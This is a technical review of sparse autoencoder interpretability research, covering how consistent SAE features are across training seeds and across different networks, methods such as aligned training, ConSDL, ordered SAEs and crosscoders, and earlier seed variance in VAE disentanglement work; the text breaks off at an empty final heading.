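They also tested whether the latents became more useful for steering, which means adding a latent's decoder vector to the model's activations to change the text it generates. A language model judged 6.3% of attempts successful for ordinary latents and 13.0% for penalised ones. The 13.0% figure excludes 115 of the 300 penalised latents they sampled, because those had no valid explanation. Counting them all as failures would lower the rate to 8%.

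### Aligning encoders and decoders

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, change how the encoder and decoder relate. They require the encoder vector $e$ and decoder vector $d$ of every latent to have an inner product of one. Suppose a single latent has to reconstruct an activation $x$ exactly, without biases. Then $x$ must be a multiple of $d$, say $x = \alpha d$, and

$$\alpha d = (e \cdot \alpha d)\, d \;\Rightarrow\; e \cdot d = 1 .$$

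To enforce this, they train an unconstrained vector $a$ and compute the encoder vector from it:

$$e = a + \frac{1 - a\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2}\, d \;\Rightarrow\; e\cdot d = a\cdot d + (1 - a\cdot d) = 1 .$$

Aligned training adds no settings to tune and almost no computation. In ordinary SAEs, the inner products form two groups, one near one and one near zero. Latents with higher inner products tend to have closer matches in other SAEs (a correlation of 0.65). Aligned training improved reconstruction and almost eliminated dead latents, which made up about 20% of the 4,096 latents in ordinary L1 SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, it also made TopK SAEs with different seeds more similar throughout training, though the paper shows this gain only in a graph.

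Brzozowski and Chung argue that the constraint stops training runs with different seeds from learning rotated but equally good dictionaries. This seems doubtful, because on Gemma the constraint removes only one of the 2,304 dimensions in which each encoder vector can move. The vector can still tilt in any direction perpendicular to $d$, and the constraint doesn't apply to the decoder vectors.

A simpler explanation is that there are fewer dead latents. Suppose 20% of latents are dead and match at a chance level of 0.1, while the others average 0.8. The overall average is 0.66. If training revives the dead latents and they match as well as the others, the average rises to 0.80, even though no other latent has become more consistent. Reporting the score for live latents only would show how much of the gain this explains.

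There is little evidence that aligned latents are more accurate. They usually did better at correcting a biased classifier, but Chanin found this kind of test unreliable when it removes many latents.

### Finding better codes

A one-step encoder can't recover every sparse code. If its errors also lead training runs to learn different dictionaries, more accurate codes should raise agreement between runs. *Beyond SAEs* tested this with ConSDL, a method that has no encoder. For each input, ConSDL runs 30 steps of a standard algorithm to find a sparse code for the current dictionary. It then corrects the sizes of the active entries, which the sparsity penalty has made too small, and updates the dictionary. An extra penalty applies when latents that fire together point in similar directions.

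On synthetic data with 3,072 to 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, ConSDL recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those with the largest dictionaries and most uneven feature frequencies, where ordinary SAEs often failed. Improving the codes only after training helped when an SAE had learned a good dictionary, but hardly at all when it had learned a poor one, so good codes seem to matter while the dictionary is forming. These results are strong evidence that ConSDL improves accuracy, but only on data that consist of sparse sums of independent features, as the method assumes.

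The gains on real networks were smaller. Across two image models and two language models, ConSDL's matched decoder vectors had an average cosine of 0.84, and their activations had an average correlation of 0.78. These scores were 18% and 36% above the average of six other types of SAE, but only 2% and 13% above the best of them on each measure. The comparison slightly favours ConSDL because its sparsity penalty was chosen partly by its consistency score, which wasn't an option for most of the other types. Training the largest ConSDL dictionaries on Pythia-160M took about ten times as long as training TopK SAEs, excluding the time spent running Pythia.

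An ablation also showed that the consistency score can rise while the dictionary becomes less informative. On the image model CLIP, removing the penalty on similar latents raised the average cosine from 0.78 to 0.85, but it also raised the number of near-duplicate latents from 1 to 5,564 out of 12,288. When every run has many copies of the same few directions, the copies are easy to match, which raises the score.

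Nelson and colleagues tried to remove specific sources of ambiguity from TopK SAEs. They let latents take negative values, so that one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. They also penalised overlap between latents that might fire together. For the set $S$ of the $2k$ latents with the largest encoder values on an input, the penalty is equivalent to

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \ne j \in S} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2 .$$

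This makes it harder for two different codes to produce nearly the same activation vector. Finally, they replaced the one-step encoder with a learned five-step encoder. The table shows the average cosine similarity of matched decoder vectors, and then the overlap between the sets of latents that two runs activate on the same input.

| SAE | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
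| TopK | 0.606 / 0.113 | 0.813 / 0.398 | 0.836 / 0.519 |
| With negative values | 0.935 / 0.487 | 0.873 / 0.631 | 0.862 / 0.524 |
| With overlap penalty as well | 0.933 / 0.487 | 0.858 / 0.526 | 0.846 / 0.585 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 0.999 / 0.997 | 0.797 / 0.375 | 0.807 / 0.356 |

Allowing negative values raised consistency in every setting, but the gain on synthetic data arises partly because the true codes there include negative values, which an ordinary TopK SAE can represent only by using two latents per feature. The five-step encoder made runs agree almost perfectly on synthetic data but reduced agreement on both real networks, even though it gave the best reconstructions. Nelson and colleagues conclude that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle for this encoder.

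The five-step encoder has to learn additional weights, which can differ between runs. ConSDL's algorithm has no weights of its own, so the dictionary and the input fully determine each code. This difference may explain the apparent conflict with ConSDL's success. Better codes may raise agreement only when the method that computes them adds no new source of variation.

### Putting latents in order

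The ordered SAEs of Wang and colleagues reconstruct each activation from only the first $\ell$ latents, for many values of $\ell$, which encourages the SAE to put its most useful latents first. Wang and colleagues present a theorem that such an SAE recovers the true features in order of frequency if the spark condition holds and training finds the best solution. However, matching already ignores order, along with other harmless differences, and uniqueness in every other respect comes from the spark condition. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect higher matched scores.

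In practice, ordering can still help training. On synthetic data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, Wang and colleagues compared ten seeds of each type:

| SAE | Agreement between runs | Match with true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 |

Accuracy rose much more than agreement. For the ordered SAEs, agreement was about the square of accuracy, as we would expect if different runs made unrelated errors. The plain TopK SAEs agreed with each other more than with the ground truth, so their errors must have been correlated. Agreement therefore overstated their accuracy, whereas Song and colleagues treat it as a lower bound.

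The advantage of ordering did not carry over to other tests. On synthetic data modelled on Song and colleagues' experiments, ordered SAEs were only about as consistent as TopK SAEs and reconstructed less well. On Gemma-2 2B, the first thousand or so latents of ordered SAEs agreed better than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but average agreement over all 4,096 was lower. Ordered SAEs also took more compute to train.

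### Testing for a removed ambiguity

Suppose an objective has two equally good dictionaries, $A$ and $B$, and each run reaches whichever is closer to its starting point. If all runs start near $A$, they will agree completely, but the answer is no better determined, because $B$ remains just as good. A constraint that rules out $B$, or a penalty that raises its loss, would make the answer better determined and lead runs to $A$ from other starting points too.

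A valid test has to vary every arbitrary choice, including the initial encoder and decoder weights, the order of the data, and anything computed in advance, such as k-means centres. Few studies do this. Brzozowski and Chung inspected Song and colleagues' code and found that the runs differ in initial weights but use the same data order, as in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. *Beyond SAEs* varied both the initial weights and the data order. Even Brzozowski and Chung's randomised archetypal SAEs shared one set of centres, although k-means also has random starting points. If repeating k-means with new seeds and new samples of activations always gave the same centres, starting from them would no longer be an arbitrary choice.

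Tracking the distance between runs during training also helps, because the distance should start near chance and fall if the data determine the dictionary. A more direct test would take two dictionaries that disagree but have equal loss, then continue training both with the proposed constraint. The two should converge if the constraint removes the ambiguity between them. If they stay apart, either the ambiguity remains or training can't get from one solution to the other.

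A constraint can also remove a real ambiguity by selecting the wrong answer, as the L1 penalty does in the earlier example of "food" and "potatoes". All seeds could then agree on that answer, even from widely varied starting points, and only a comparison with known features would reveal the error.

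## Agreement between different networks

Olah and colleagues proposed universality for image classifiers in 2020. It is the claim that analogous features and circuits (connected groups of features) form across models and tasks. Bricken and colleagues used SAEs to test the claim in 2023 by matching individual latents from two one-layer language models. Comparisons of single neurons have given universality little support. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of GPT-2 in which only 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts in copies trained from other seeds.

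A few good matches are enough to show that some features recur across networks, but to show that most do, researchers have to count all the latents, including those nobody can interpret. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) propose and test a looser form of agreement, in which SAEs on different networks may learn different latents whose decoder vectors still form similar spaces, up to a rotation.

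Two networks can also perform the same task using different mechanisms. After text of the form "A B … A", both transformers and Mamba, a type of language model without attention, tend to predict B. A transformer does this with two attention heads, one that records which token came before and one that finds the earlier A. Wang and colleagues found that Mamba merges A and B with a short convolution and stores the result one token later. Chughtai and colleagues call this kind of similarity weak universality, and use strong universality for networks that develop the same features and circuits.

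### Different coordinates

Decoder vectors from two networks are hard to compare because each network has its own coordinates. If a layer multiplies an activation vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, a rotation $R$ of the activations cancels out when the weights absorb its inverse:

$$(W R^\top)(R x) = W x .$$

Networks' freedom to store the same features in different directions isn't always exact, because some components, such as layer normalisation, treat certain directions differently from others. But if two copies stored the same features in unrelated directions, the average cosine between nearest-neighbour decoder vectors would be only about 0.16, the chance level for 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions. If the networks differ in width, their decoder vectors have different numbers of entries, so the cosine between them is undefined.

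One solution is to run the same text through both networks and correlate the latents' activations token by token. This works even if the networks have different widths, but both must split text into the same tokens.

Another is to estimate the rotation. Let the rows of $X_A$ and $X_B$ be the two networks' centred activations on the same tokens. The orthogonal Procrustes method finds

$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I} \lVert X_B O - X_A \rVert_F .$$

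If $X_B^\top X_A$ has the singular value decomposition $U S V^\top$, then $R = UV^\top$. This method requires networks of equal width. For language models of different sizes, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted more general linear maps with an offset and used them to initialize a large model's SAE from a small model's.

A third approach trains one dictionary on both networks at once, which makes the latents correspond by construction.

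### Pythia and Mamba

Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind ordered SAEs) made the most useful comparison, because they applied one measure at three levels. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents after every layer of Pythia-160M and of a Mamba model of similar size. Both models were trained on the Pile and use the same tokens. For each Pythia latent $i$, they computed the highest correlation with any latent $j$ in any layer of Mamba, over 1 million tokens:

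$$\rho_i = \max_j \; \mathrm{corr}(z_i, z'_j).$$

They then repeated this with a second Pythia trained from another seed, and with a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia.

| What differs | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the SAEs | 0.81 |
| The SAEs and the network's seed | 0.76 |
| The SAEs, the seed and the architecture | 0.74 |

The Pythia–Mamba average is 0.26 below a perfect correlation, but the average for two sets of SAEs on the same Pythia (first row) is already 0.19 below. Nearly three-quarters of the apparent difference between Pythia and Mamba therefore arises without any change of network. Retraining Pythia accounts for another 0.05, and changing the architecture for only 0.02. This split is rough because averages of maxima don't generally add up this way.

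Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, and a latent from Pythia's layer $l$ usually has its best match near Mamba's layer $2l$, at about the same relative depth. More than 30% of Pythia latents had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Neurons compared in the same way showed almost no similarity.

Wang and colleagues found that the best-matched latents, with correlations near 1, typically fired on individual tokens, such as a particular prefix, digit or punctuation mark. Latents for more complex patterns usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, often because the two matched latents fired on the same theme but with different strengths. Most latents with correlations below about 0.2 were uninterpretable.

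A single-token latent may reveal little about what a network has learned, since Heap and colleagues also found such latents in networks with random weights. Two random networks given the same text both preserve each token's identity, so their single-token latents could match almost perfectly. None of the comparisons in the table includes random networks, so we don't know how much of the agreement would remain if the networks were untrained.

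Rare latents can also match by accident. If one latent fires on $m$ tokens, another on $m'$, and both on $k$ tokens, always with the same strength, their correlation is about $k/\sqrt{mm'}$. A latent that fires on two tokens out of a million has a correlation of 0.71 with one that fires on only one of those two. Each Pythia latent was compared with about 590,000 Mamba latents, so such coincidences may be fairly common among the rarest latents. Comparing neurons doesn't test for this, because neurons fire far more often.

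### Similar spaces

Lan and colleagues studied relations between latents. They paired each latent with the most correlated latent in the other network. They then removed pairs whose strongest activations included punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs in which several latents shared a partner. About 20% of the pairs usually remained.

They used two measures to compare the decoder vectors of these pairs. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of vectors to its main directions, then finds linear combinations of the two sets that correlate as strongly as possible. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every two latents within each network, then correlates the two lists. Rotating a network's coordinates changes neither score.

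For the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs, and the RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. The same method gave an SVCCA score of 0.3 for a late layer of two Llama 3 models, after filtering had left only 7% of the pairs. Early layers scored much lower than middle layers in most comparisons, and the first layer never scored significantly above chance.

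SVCCA allows each space to be stretched as well as rotated, while RSA doesn't. A high SVCCA score and a low RSA score would therefore fit spaces that correspond only after stretching, which would contradict the claim that they are alike up to rotation. But RSA may also be low because most decoder vectors are nearly perpendicular, so most of the distances between them are almost equal and small errors can easily change their order.

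Groups of latents with related meanings often scored well. In Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, 24 pairs of latents for emotion words had an SVCCA of 0.83, and shuffling the pairs within the group lowered it to 0.15. But in two Gemma models, latents for countries scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 after shuffling, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Shuffling is a weak baseline because it only tests whether the pairing carries any information, so even a modest correspondence would beat it. The filters also select latents that respond to the same words in both networks, which are the ones most likely to have similar relations. A score of 0.70 therefore describes only about a fifth of the latents. Lan and colleagues conclude that SAEs can capture weakly universal features but don't do so consistently, and that many parts of the spaces don't match.

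One test compared SAEs trained on a Pythia-70m with randomised weights to SAEs trained on the real Pythia-70m. Their similarity was very low, and only 1% of pairs survived the filters. This is some evidence that the method detects learned structure. But the SAEs in this test were trained on only 100 million tokens, and even SAEs of that quality trained on real networks kept only 2% to 4% of their pairs. Because only one of the two networks was random, the test also doesn't show how much two random networks would agree.

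### A rotation between Pythia seeds

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, Jordan McCann trained SAEs on nine copies of Pythia-70m, each trained from a different seed, and on a tiny transformer that checks whether brackets match. One copy's SAE did badly on another copy's activations. On Pythia, the average explained variance ranged from 0.75 in the best layer to −2.11 in the worst, where a negative value means that the SAE does worse than always predicting the average activation. After McCann rotated the activations with the Procrustes method, explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

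McCann's post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, concludes that networks learn the same features up to a random rotation. We would expect the failure before rotation if each network's coordinates are arbitrary. It is less clear whether the recovery after rotation shows that the features are the same.

McCann's control suggests that high explained variance is easy to get. On the bracket network, the SAEs explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, even though such noise contains no sparse features. They explained only slightly more, 97.6% to 99.0%, for the rotated activations of other copies. Most of the recovery therefore requires only that the rotation line up the directions in which activations vary most. McCann reports no such control for Pythia.

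A better test is whether the same latents fire on the same tokens. McCann ran the same SAE on two copies of Pythia, so differences between SAEs could not affect the result. Rotation raised the average correlation of a latent's activations across the two copies from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. After rotation, 15% to 51% of latents had a correlation above 0.5. A rotation thus explains a good deal of the difference between the copies, but leaves much more unexplained than the recovered variance suggests.

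Even a moderate rotation of a model's activations can prevent an SAE from reconstructing them accurately. When McCann applied an SAE across two stages of a single Pythia training run, explained variance fell from 0.91 to −0.86. Applying a fitted rotation raised it to 0.73. The size of that rotation implies that the average direction kept a cosine of about 0.72 with its earlier position. McCann calls this the most dubious part of the work because it covers one layer and one pair of checkpoints.

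### Is the rotation random?

McCann argues that the rotation between two copies is a uniformly random one. One piece of evidence is its distance from the identity matrix $I$, which averages 31.99 on Pythia. A random rotation in 512 dimensions would give $\sqrt{2 \cdot 512} = 32$. However,

$$\lVert R - I \rVert_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R),$$

so this match shows only that the trace of $R$ is close to zero. McCann also found that the eigenvalues of $R$ are spread around the unit circle as they would be for a random rotation.

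A very orderly matrix can pass both tests. For example, the matrix that moves every coordinate along by one place and the last coordinate to the front has a trace of exactly zero and perfectly evenly spaced eigenvalues. McCann rules out this matrix by showing that $R$ is far from every permutation of the coordinates, but the same shift written in other axes would pass all three tests. The results show that the copies' coordinates are different enough to explain why SAEs don't transfer, but they don't establish that the rotation is uniformly random.

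### Decoder cosines that are too high

The study also reports that decoder vectors from different copies match closely even before any rotation. On Pythia, the average cosine similarity between a vector and its best match was 0.91 to 0.93, and at intermediate layers at least 99% of latents had a match above 0.5. McCann takes this as a warning that decoder vectors can agree even when encoders fail.

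If the decoder vectors follow the networks' features, these cosines are incompatible with a random rotation, which would lower the average best match to the chance level of about 0.16. An offset common to all the latents of one SAE can't explain the higher cosines, because the rotation would move the offset too. A special rotation might happen to map all 4,096 directions onto one another, but each pair of copies would need its own such rotation.

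The figure is higher than those for SAEs trained on one network with different seeds, even though those comparisons involve no rotation. The best type of SAE in Song and colleagues' tests averaged 0.82.

The likeliest explanation is that all the SAEs started from the same random weights. Suppose each decoder vector consists of a part that points along its starting direction $w$ and an unrelated part that depends on the network:

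$$a = \alpha w + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\, e, \qquad b = \alpha w + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\, e'.$$

If $e$, $e'$ and $w$ are mutually perpendicular, then $a \cdot b = \alpha^2$. A cosine of 0.92 requires $\alpha = 0.96$, so each vector moved only about 16 degrees during training. A script that sets the same seed before training each SAE would be enough to produce this agreement. The Gemma Scope SAEs, for example, share a seed.

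SAEs whose decoders barely changed during training could still reconstruct activations well. A set of 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions can reproduce any activation if enough latents are active, and the paper doesn't report how many were active.

This is an inference, since the paper doesn't state how the SAEs were initialised, but it would be easy to check. If the SAEs started from the same initialisation, retraining them from separate seeds should lower the cosines to about 0.16. Rotating one dictionary into the other network's coordinates should also lower the current cosines, whereas it should raise them if the latents really correspond.

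In criticizing earlier work, McCann also wrongly lists Lan and colleagues among those who rely on decoder cosines to compare models. Lan and colleagues pair latents by activation correlation, following Bricken and colleagues, and then use measures unaffected by rotation.

### Why different networks can seem to agree more

Comparisons between different networks have given scores of 0.70 or 0.74, or matches for 99% of latents. These results look paradoxical beside the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for two SAEs on Llama 3 8B, because it would be strange for two networks to agree more closely than two SAEs trained on the same network.

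The measures differ in ways that all favour the comparisons between networks.

| Comparison | How latents are paired | Latents included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two SAEs on Llama 3 8B (Paulo and Belrose) | One-to-one, same layer, encoder and decoder | All | 30% shared |
| Pythia-160M and Mamba (Wang and colleagues) | Most correlated latent in any layer | All | Average correlation 0.74 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B (Lan and colleagues) | Most correlated latent, then filters | Typically 20% | SVCCA 0.70 |
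| Copies of Pythia-70m (*Polymorphism Is Rotation*) | Closest decoder vector, probably from a common start | All | At least 99% above 0.5 |

Searching every layer may matter most for the Mamba result. In the residual stream, a feature can persist through several layers, and each layer has its own SAE. Suppose a feature is present in three layers and each layer's SAE has a 42% chance of finding it, independently of the others. At least one of them would find it with probability $1 - 0.58^3$, or about 80%. A search of all layers would therefore find a match for most latents, even though most would have no match between SAEs for the same layer.

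The paradox disappears when the method stays the same. In Wang and colleagues' results, agreement is highest between two sets of SAEs on one network, lower between SAEs on two copies of that network, and lowest between SAEs on Pythia and SAEs on Mamba.

Geometry also limits how far agreement across networks can exceed agreement between SAEs on the same network. If two SAEs on one network each have a latent whose correlation with the same latent on another network is $c$, those two latents have a correlation of at least $2c^2 - 1$ with each other, or about 0.81 for $c = 0.95$. Latents that reliably have close matches in other networks must therefore also have close matches in other SAEs on their own network.

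A single study by Lan and colleagues contains an apparent exception. Two SAEs trained on Pythia-70m with different seeds had an average SVCCA of only 0.376 in the same layer, well below the 0.70 for two Gemma models. But these SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens, while the public Pythia SAEs used in the main comparisons were trained on 82 times as many. On a one-layer model trained on children's stories, two SAEs with different seeds scored 0.94, with up to 80% of the latents included. Same-network agreement can therefore be higher or lower than 0.70, depending on the network and the SAEs, so a baseline from one setting can't be used for another.

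### Correcting for the SAEs

A simple model shows why agreement between SAEs on different networks should be compared with agreement between SAEs on the same network. Suppose every feature of a network has the same chance $q$ of getting a latent in any one SAE, and a fraction $u$ of the features also exist in a second network. Two SAEs on the first network then share a fraction $q$ of their latents, while SAEs on the two networks share a fraction $qu$. Dividing the second fraction by the first gives $u$, which measures universality.

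If two SAEs on one network shared 42% of their latents and SAEs on different networks shared 36%, the estimate of $u$ would be 36/42, or 86%. Someone who saw only the 36% might conclude that most features are specific to one network. Both rates must be measured with the same matching rule, on SAEs of the same type, width, sparsity and training length.

SAEs find common features more reliably than rare ones, and common features may also be more likely to exist in both networks. The ratio then mostly describes common features and could overstate how many rare ones the networks share. It also can't correct for features that no SAE finds.

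A shared seed would distort the estimate in either direction. If only the SAEs on the first network share a seed, the baseline is too high, which makes the networks look too different. The networks look too similar if the SAEs on both start from the same initialization, as probably happened with the Pythia copies. The same concern applies to Lan and colleagues' comparison of Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version, which used public SAEs of equal width.

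### One dictionary for several networks

Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoid matching altogether. A crosscoder gives two networks a single code $z$ for each input and a separate decoder for each network:

$$\hat{x}_A = D_A z, \qquad \hat{x}_B = D_B z .$$

Latent $i$ writes column $i$ of $D_A$ in one network and column $i$ of $D_B$ in the other. The two columns can point in unrelated directions, so the networks don't need to share a coordinate system. If a latent's column is close to zero in one decoder, the latent belongs only to the other network. Thasarathan and colleagues (2025) developed a related method, universal SAEs, in which a code computed from one network's activations has to reconstruct the activations of all the networks. *SharedSAE* (2026) takes up the idea of one dictionary for several language models.

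Joint training can find correspondences that separate SAEs miss, because a feature that gets a latent for one network automatically gets one for the other. It can also create correspondences, because a limit on active latents favors representing two features with one latent instead of two.

Suppose network A has a feature for medical terms and network B has one for text about hospitals. They are active together on 9% of inputs, and each is active alone on another 1%. A joint latent that writes both directions reconstructs the 9% perfectly. On the 2% where only one feature is active, its error is lowest when it fires at half strength, which leaves a squared error of 0.5 if each feature has size one. Averaged over all inputs, this error is 0.01. The joint latent also frees a place among the active latents on 9% of inputs. If using that place for something else lowers the error on those inputs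 by more than 0.11 on average, the joint latent gives a lower total error. Training will then favor it, and the dictionary will contain a shared feature that neither network has.

A universal SAE favors shared latents even more strongly, because information that only one network contains can't help to reconstruct the others. The training objective therefore partly determines the proportion of shared latents in a joint dictionary. To interpret that proportion, researchers need to know how many shared latents the same method would produce for a trained network paired with a random one.

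Joint training doesn't remove the dependence on the seed either. Each run might divide the activations differently in both networks at once, so a fair test would compare dictionaries from separate joint runs, as with coupled SAEs.

### Networks, data and identifiability

If networks agree more than these baselines predict, they may have learned the same way of representing the world, or they may preserve the same simple facts about their input. Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same text, split into the same tokens, so some similarity in their activations would arise from the data alone.

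*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) shows how to separate these possibilities. Across 162 image models, it scored how far each dimension of a model's representation recurs in other models. Trained models averaged 0.196, compared with 0.030 for random noise and 0.031 for dimensions taken directly from the pixels, so the agreement doesn't simply reflect the strongest patterns in the images. Untrained networks scored significantly differently from trained ones, but agreement among them still predicted accuracy on a task of picking the odd object out (a correlation of 0.67). Some recurring structure may therefore come from the architecture and the images rather than from learning. The same controls would suit SAE comparisons of language models, which the study did not include.

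None of this settles whether one network's features are identifiable. Suppose that network B's activations were exactly those of network A, rotated by $R$. For any SAE on A with encoder $W$ and decoder $D$, we could build an SAE on B with encoder $WR^\top$ and decoder $RD$. It would give the same code $z$ for every input and have the same reconstruction error, because

$$\lVert Rx - RDz \rVert = \lVert x - Dz \rVert .$$

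Training an SAE on B would thus be the same problem as training one on A from a different starting point. If A's activations allowed many equally good dictionaries, B's would too, and if the best dictionary for A merged two features, the best one for B would also merge them. Comparing SAEs between the two networks would therefore be equivalent to comparing SAEs trained on A with different seeds.

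Separately trained networks aren't exact rotations of each other, so agreement between them is informative. A latent that appears in both networks is unlikely to be an accident of one network's weights, and is good evidence about what training on that kind of data tends to produce. Latents that don't match may be features of only one network or arbitrary results of SAE training, and comparing networks can't distinguish these possibilities without the same-network baseline.

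Failure to agree wouldn't settle the question either, because each network could have a different but unique dictionary.

Unstable latents may also follow similar patterns in different networks. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* predicts whether a latent will return under a new seed from six statistics that don't depend on the width of the network, so a classifier fitted on one model can be used on larger models and on a model from another family. This transfer requires only that SAEs become unreliable under similar conditions in each model, even if the models have no features in common.

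## The earlier case of seed variance in variational disentanglement

Like SAEs, some earlier methods for finding interpretable units gave different results with different seeds. In the late 2010s, disentanglement researchers tried to train networks whose separate units would recover the factors behind a set of images, such as an object's shape, colour and position. Retraining with a new seed often changed the result, and Nelson and colleagues liken the instability of SAEs to this problem. Most of the image collections came with labels for every factor, so researchers could check whether runs that agreed were also correct.

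### Variational autoencoders

Most of this work used the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder converts an image $x$ into a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2$ for each of a small number of units, often ten. The VAE then draws a value for each unit from the normal distribution with that mean and variance, and its decoder, a deep network, rebuilds the image from these values. A common form of the loss is

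$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathrm{Dec}(z) - x \rVert^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2 - 1\right).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second measures how far each unit's distribution is from the prior, a standard normal. A unit that does not depend on the image has $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$ and adds nothing to this term. A precise unit has a small $\sigma_j$, which makes $-\log \sigma_j^2$ large and increases the term. An ordinary VAE sets $\beta = 1$, while the β-VAE uses a larger value to encourage disentanglement. Other versions add penalties on statistical dependence between the units.

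Researchers scored the results against the known factors. One common score, the mutual information gap (MIG), measures how much more information the most informative unit carries about a factor than the second most informative unit does, as a share of the factor's total information. The gap for shape is 1 if one unit encodes shape perfectly and no other unit carries any information about it, and 0 if the top two units encode it equally well.

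### How much depended on the seed

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) ran the largest test of these methods in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They trained six types of VAE at six regularisation strengths (the weight on the extra penalty) with 50 seeds on each of seven image data sets, more than 12,000 models in total. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that they computed over 150,000 scores.

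On average, the type of VAE explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Type and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed. The seed therefore explained slightly more of the variance than the type of VAE did, and a lucky run with a poor setting often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one. These shares depend on what the study varied. A wider range of regularisation strengths, for example, would have reduced the seed's share.

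The 41% is a share of the variance in a correctness score. It is unrelated to the rate of agreement reported by Paulo and Belrose, who found 42% of latents in both of two SAEs. Two VAEs could get the same correctness score while making different mistakes.

Variation between seeds would matter less if researchers could recognise the good runs, but disentanglement scores require labels, which are missing where unsupervised learning is most useful. Locatello and colleagues looked for a substitute among quantities that need no labels, including the reconstruction error, the full training loss and the estimated dependence between units, but none reliably tracked the scores.

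They also tried choosing the method and strength on a labelled data set and reusing them in new runs. With a new seed but the same data set and score, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the score was different too. Each setting was trained with 50 seeds, and even a perfect choice of setting would not have identified which of them had worked.

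### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues also proved that no method can solve the problem in general. Suppose there are at least two factors $z$, they are independent, and their distribution has a density. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, but every component of $f(z)$ depends on every component of $z$.

For normally distributed factors, $f$ can be a rotation, because rotating the round Gaussian cloud described earlier leaves it unchanged. The proof extends this to other distributions by converting the factors to normal ones, rotating them and converting them back.

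Suppose the factors are an object's position and size, which are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An image has position 0.9 and size 0.5. In a standard normal distribution, 90% of values fall below 1.28 and 50% fall below 0, so the image's coordinates on the normal scale are 1.28 and 0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new coordinates of $(1.28+0)/\sqrt2$ and $(1.28-0)/\sqrt2$, or 0.91 each. Converted back to the uniform scale, both are 0.82. If the object moves to position 0.5 and its size stays the same, both new variables become 0.5. Changing one factor therefore changes both new variables, even though they are independent and uniform across the data set, just as position and size are.

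A decoder that first undoes $f$ and then draws the image produces the same images as the original decoder. An unsupervised method learns only from the images, so it can't determine which pair of variables generated them. If its units match position and size, they are entangled with respect to the other pair.

The theorem is about all possible ways of generating data taken together, so it doesn't rule out success on real images. But it means that a successful method must have some bias towards particular solutions, and that the data must suit this bias.

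### Why runs often agreed anyway

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, identified such a bias. In theory, rotating the units and adjusting the decoder to match leaves a VAE's objective unchanged. In practice, the encoder gives each unit its own variance but no correlations with the other units, probably because this is easier to compute. Rotating independent noise with unequal variances would make it correlated. The encoder can't represent correlated noise, so the loss depends on the rotation.

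They illustrate the effect with a decoder that turns two units into three outputs:

$$(x, y) \mapsto (4x + y,\; -3x + y,\; 5x - y).$$

Noise in the units adds an average squared error of $50\sigma_x^2 + 3\sigma_y^2$, where 50 and 3 are the squared lengths of the decoder's two columns. The prior term in the loss effectively limits the total precision, which fixes the product $\sigma_x\sigma_y$. If this product is 1, the noise adds an error of at least $2\sqrt{50 \cdot 3} = 24.5$, which occurs when $x$ is precise and $y$ is noisy. After a 45-degree rotation, the squared lengths are 30.5 and 22.5, and the noise adds at least 52.4. The two versions reconstruct equally well without noise, but training will favour the first because it concentrates the important variation in one unit.

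The error is lowest when the decoder's columns are perpendicular. Here that takes a further rotation of about 5 degrees from the original axes, which lowers the error to 23.2. If $x$ and $y$ were the true factors, the VAE's error would therefore be lowest on axes slightly different from the true ones. Rolínek and colleagues prove that this part of the loss favours perpendicular columns around each data point. The result resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions in which data vary most.

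An ablation supports this explanation. On dSprites, a data set of simple shapes, the β-VAE had an average disentanglement score of 0.33. When Rolínek and colleagues allowed the encoder's noise to be correlated, the score fell to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder.

The preference for particular axes disappears if two factors affect the image equally strongly. The columns then have the same length, and if they are also perpendicular, every rotation gives the same error. Different seeds could settle on different axes for such factors, like the SAE latents that may share a subspace.

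### Ranking models by agreement between seeds

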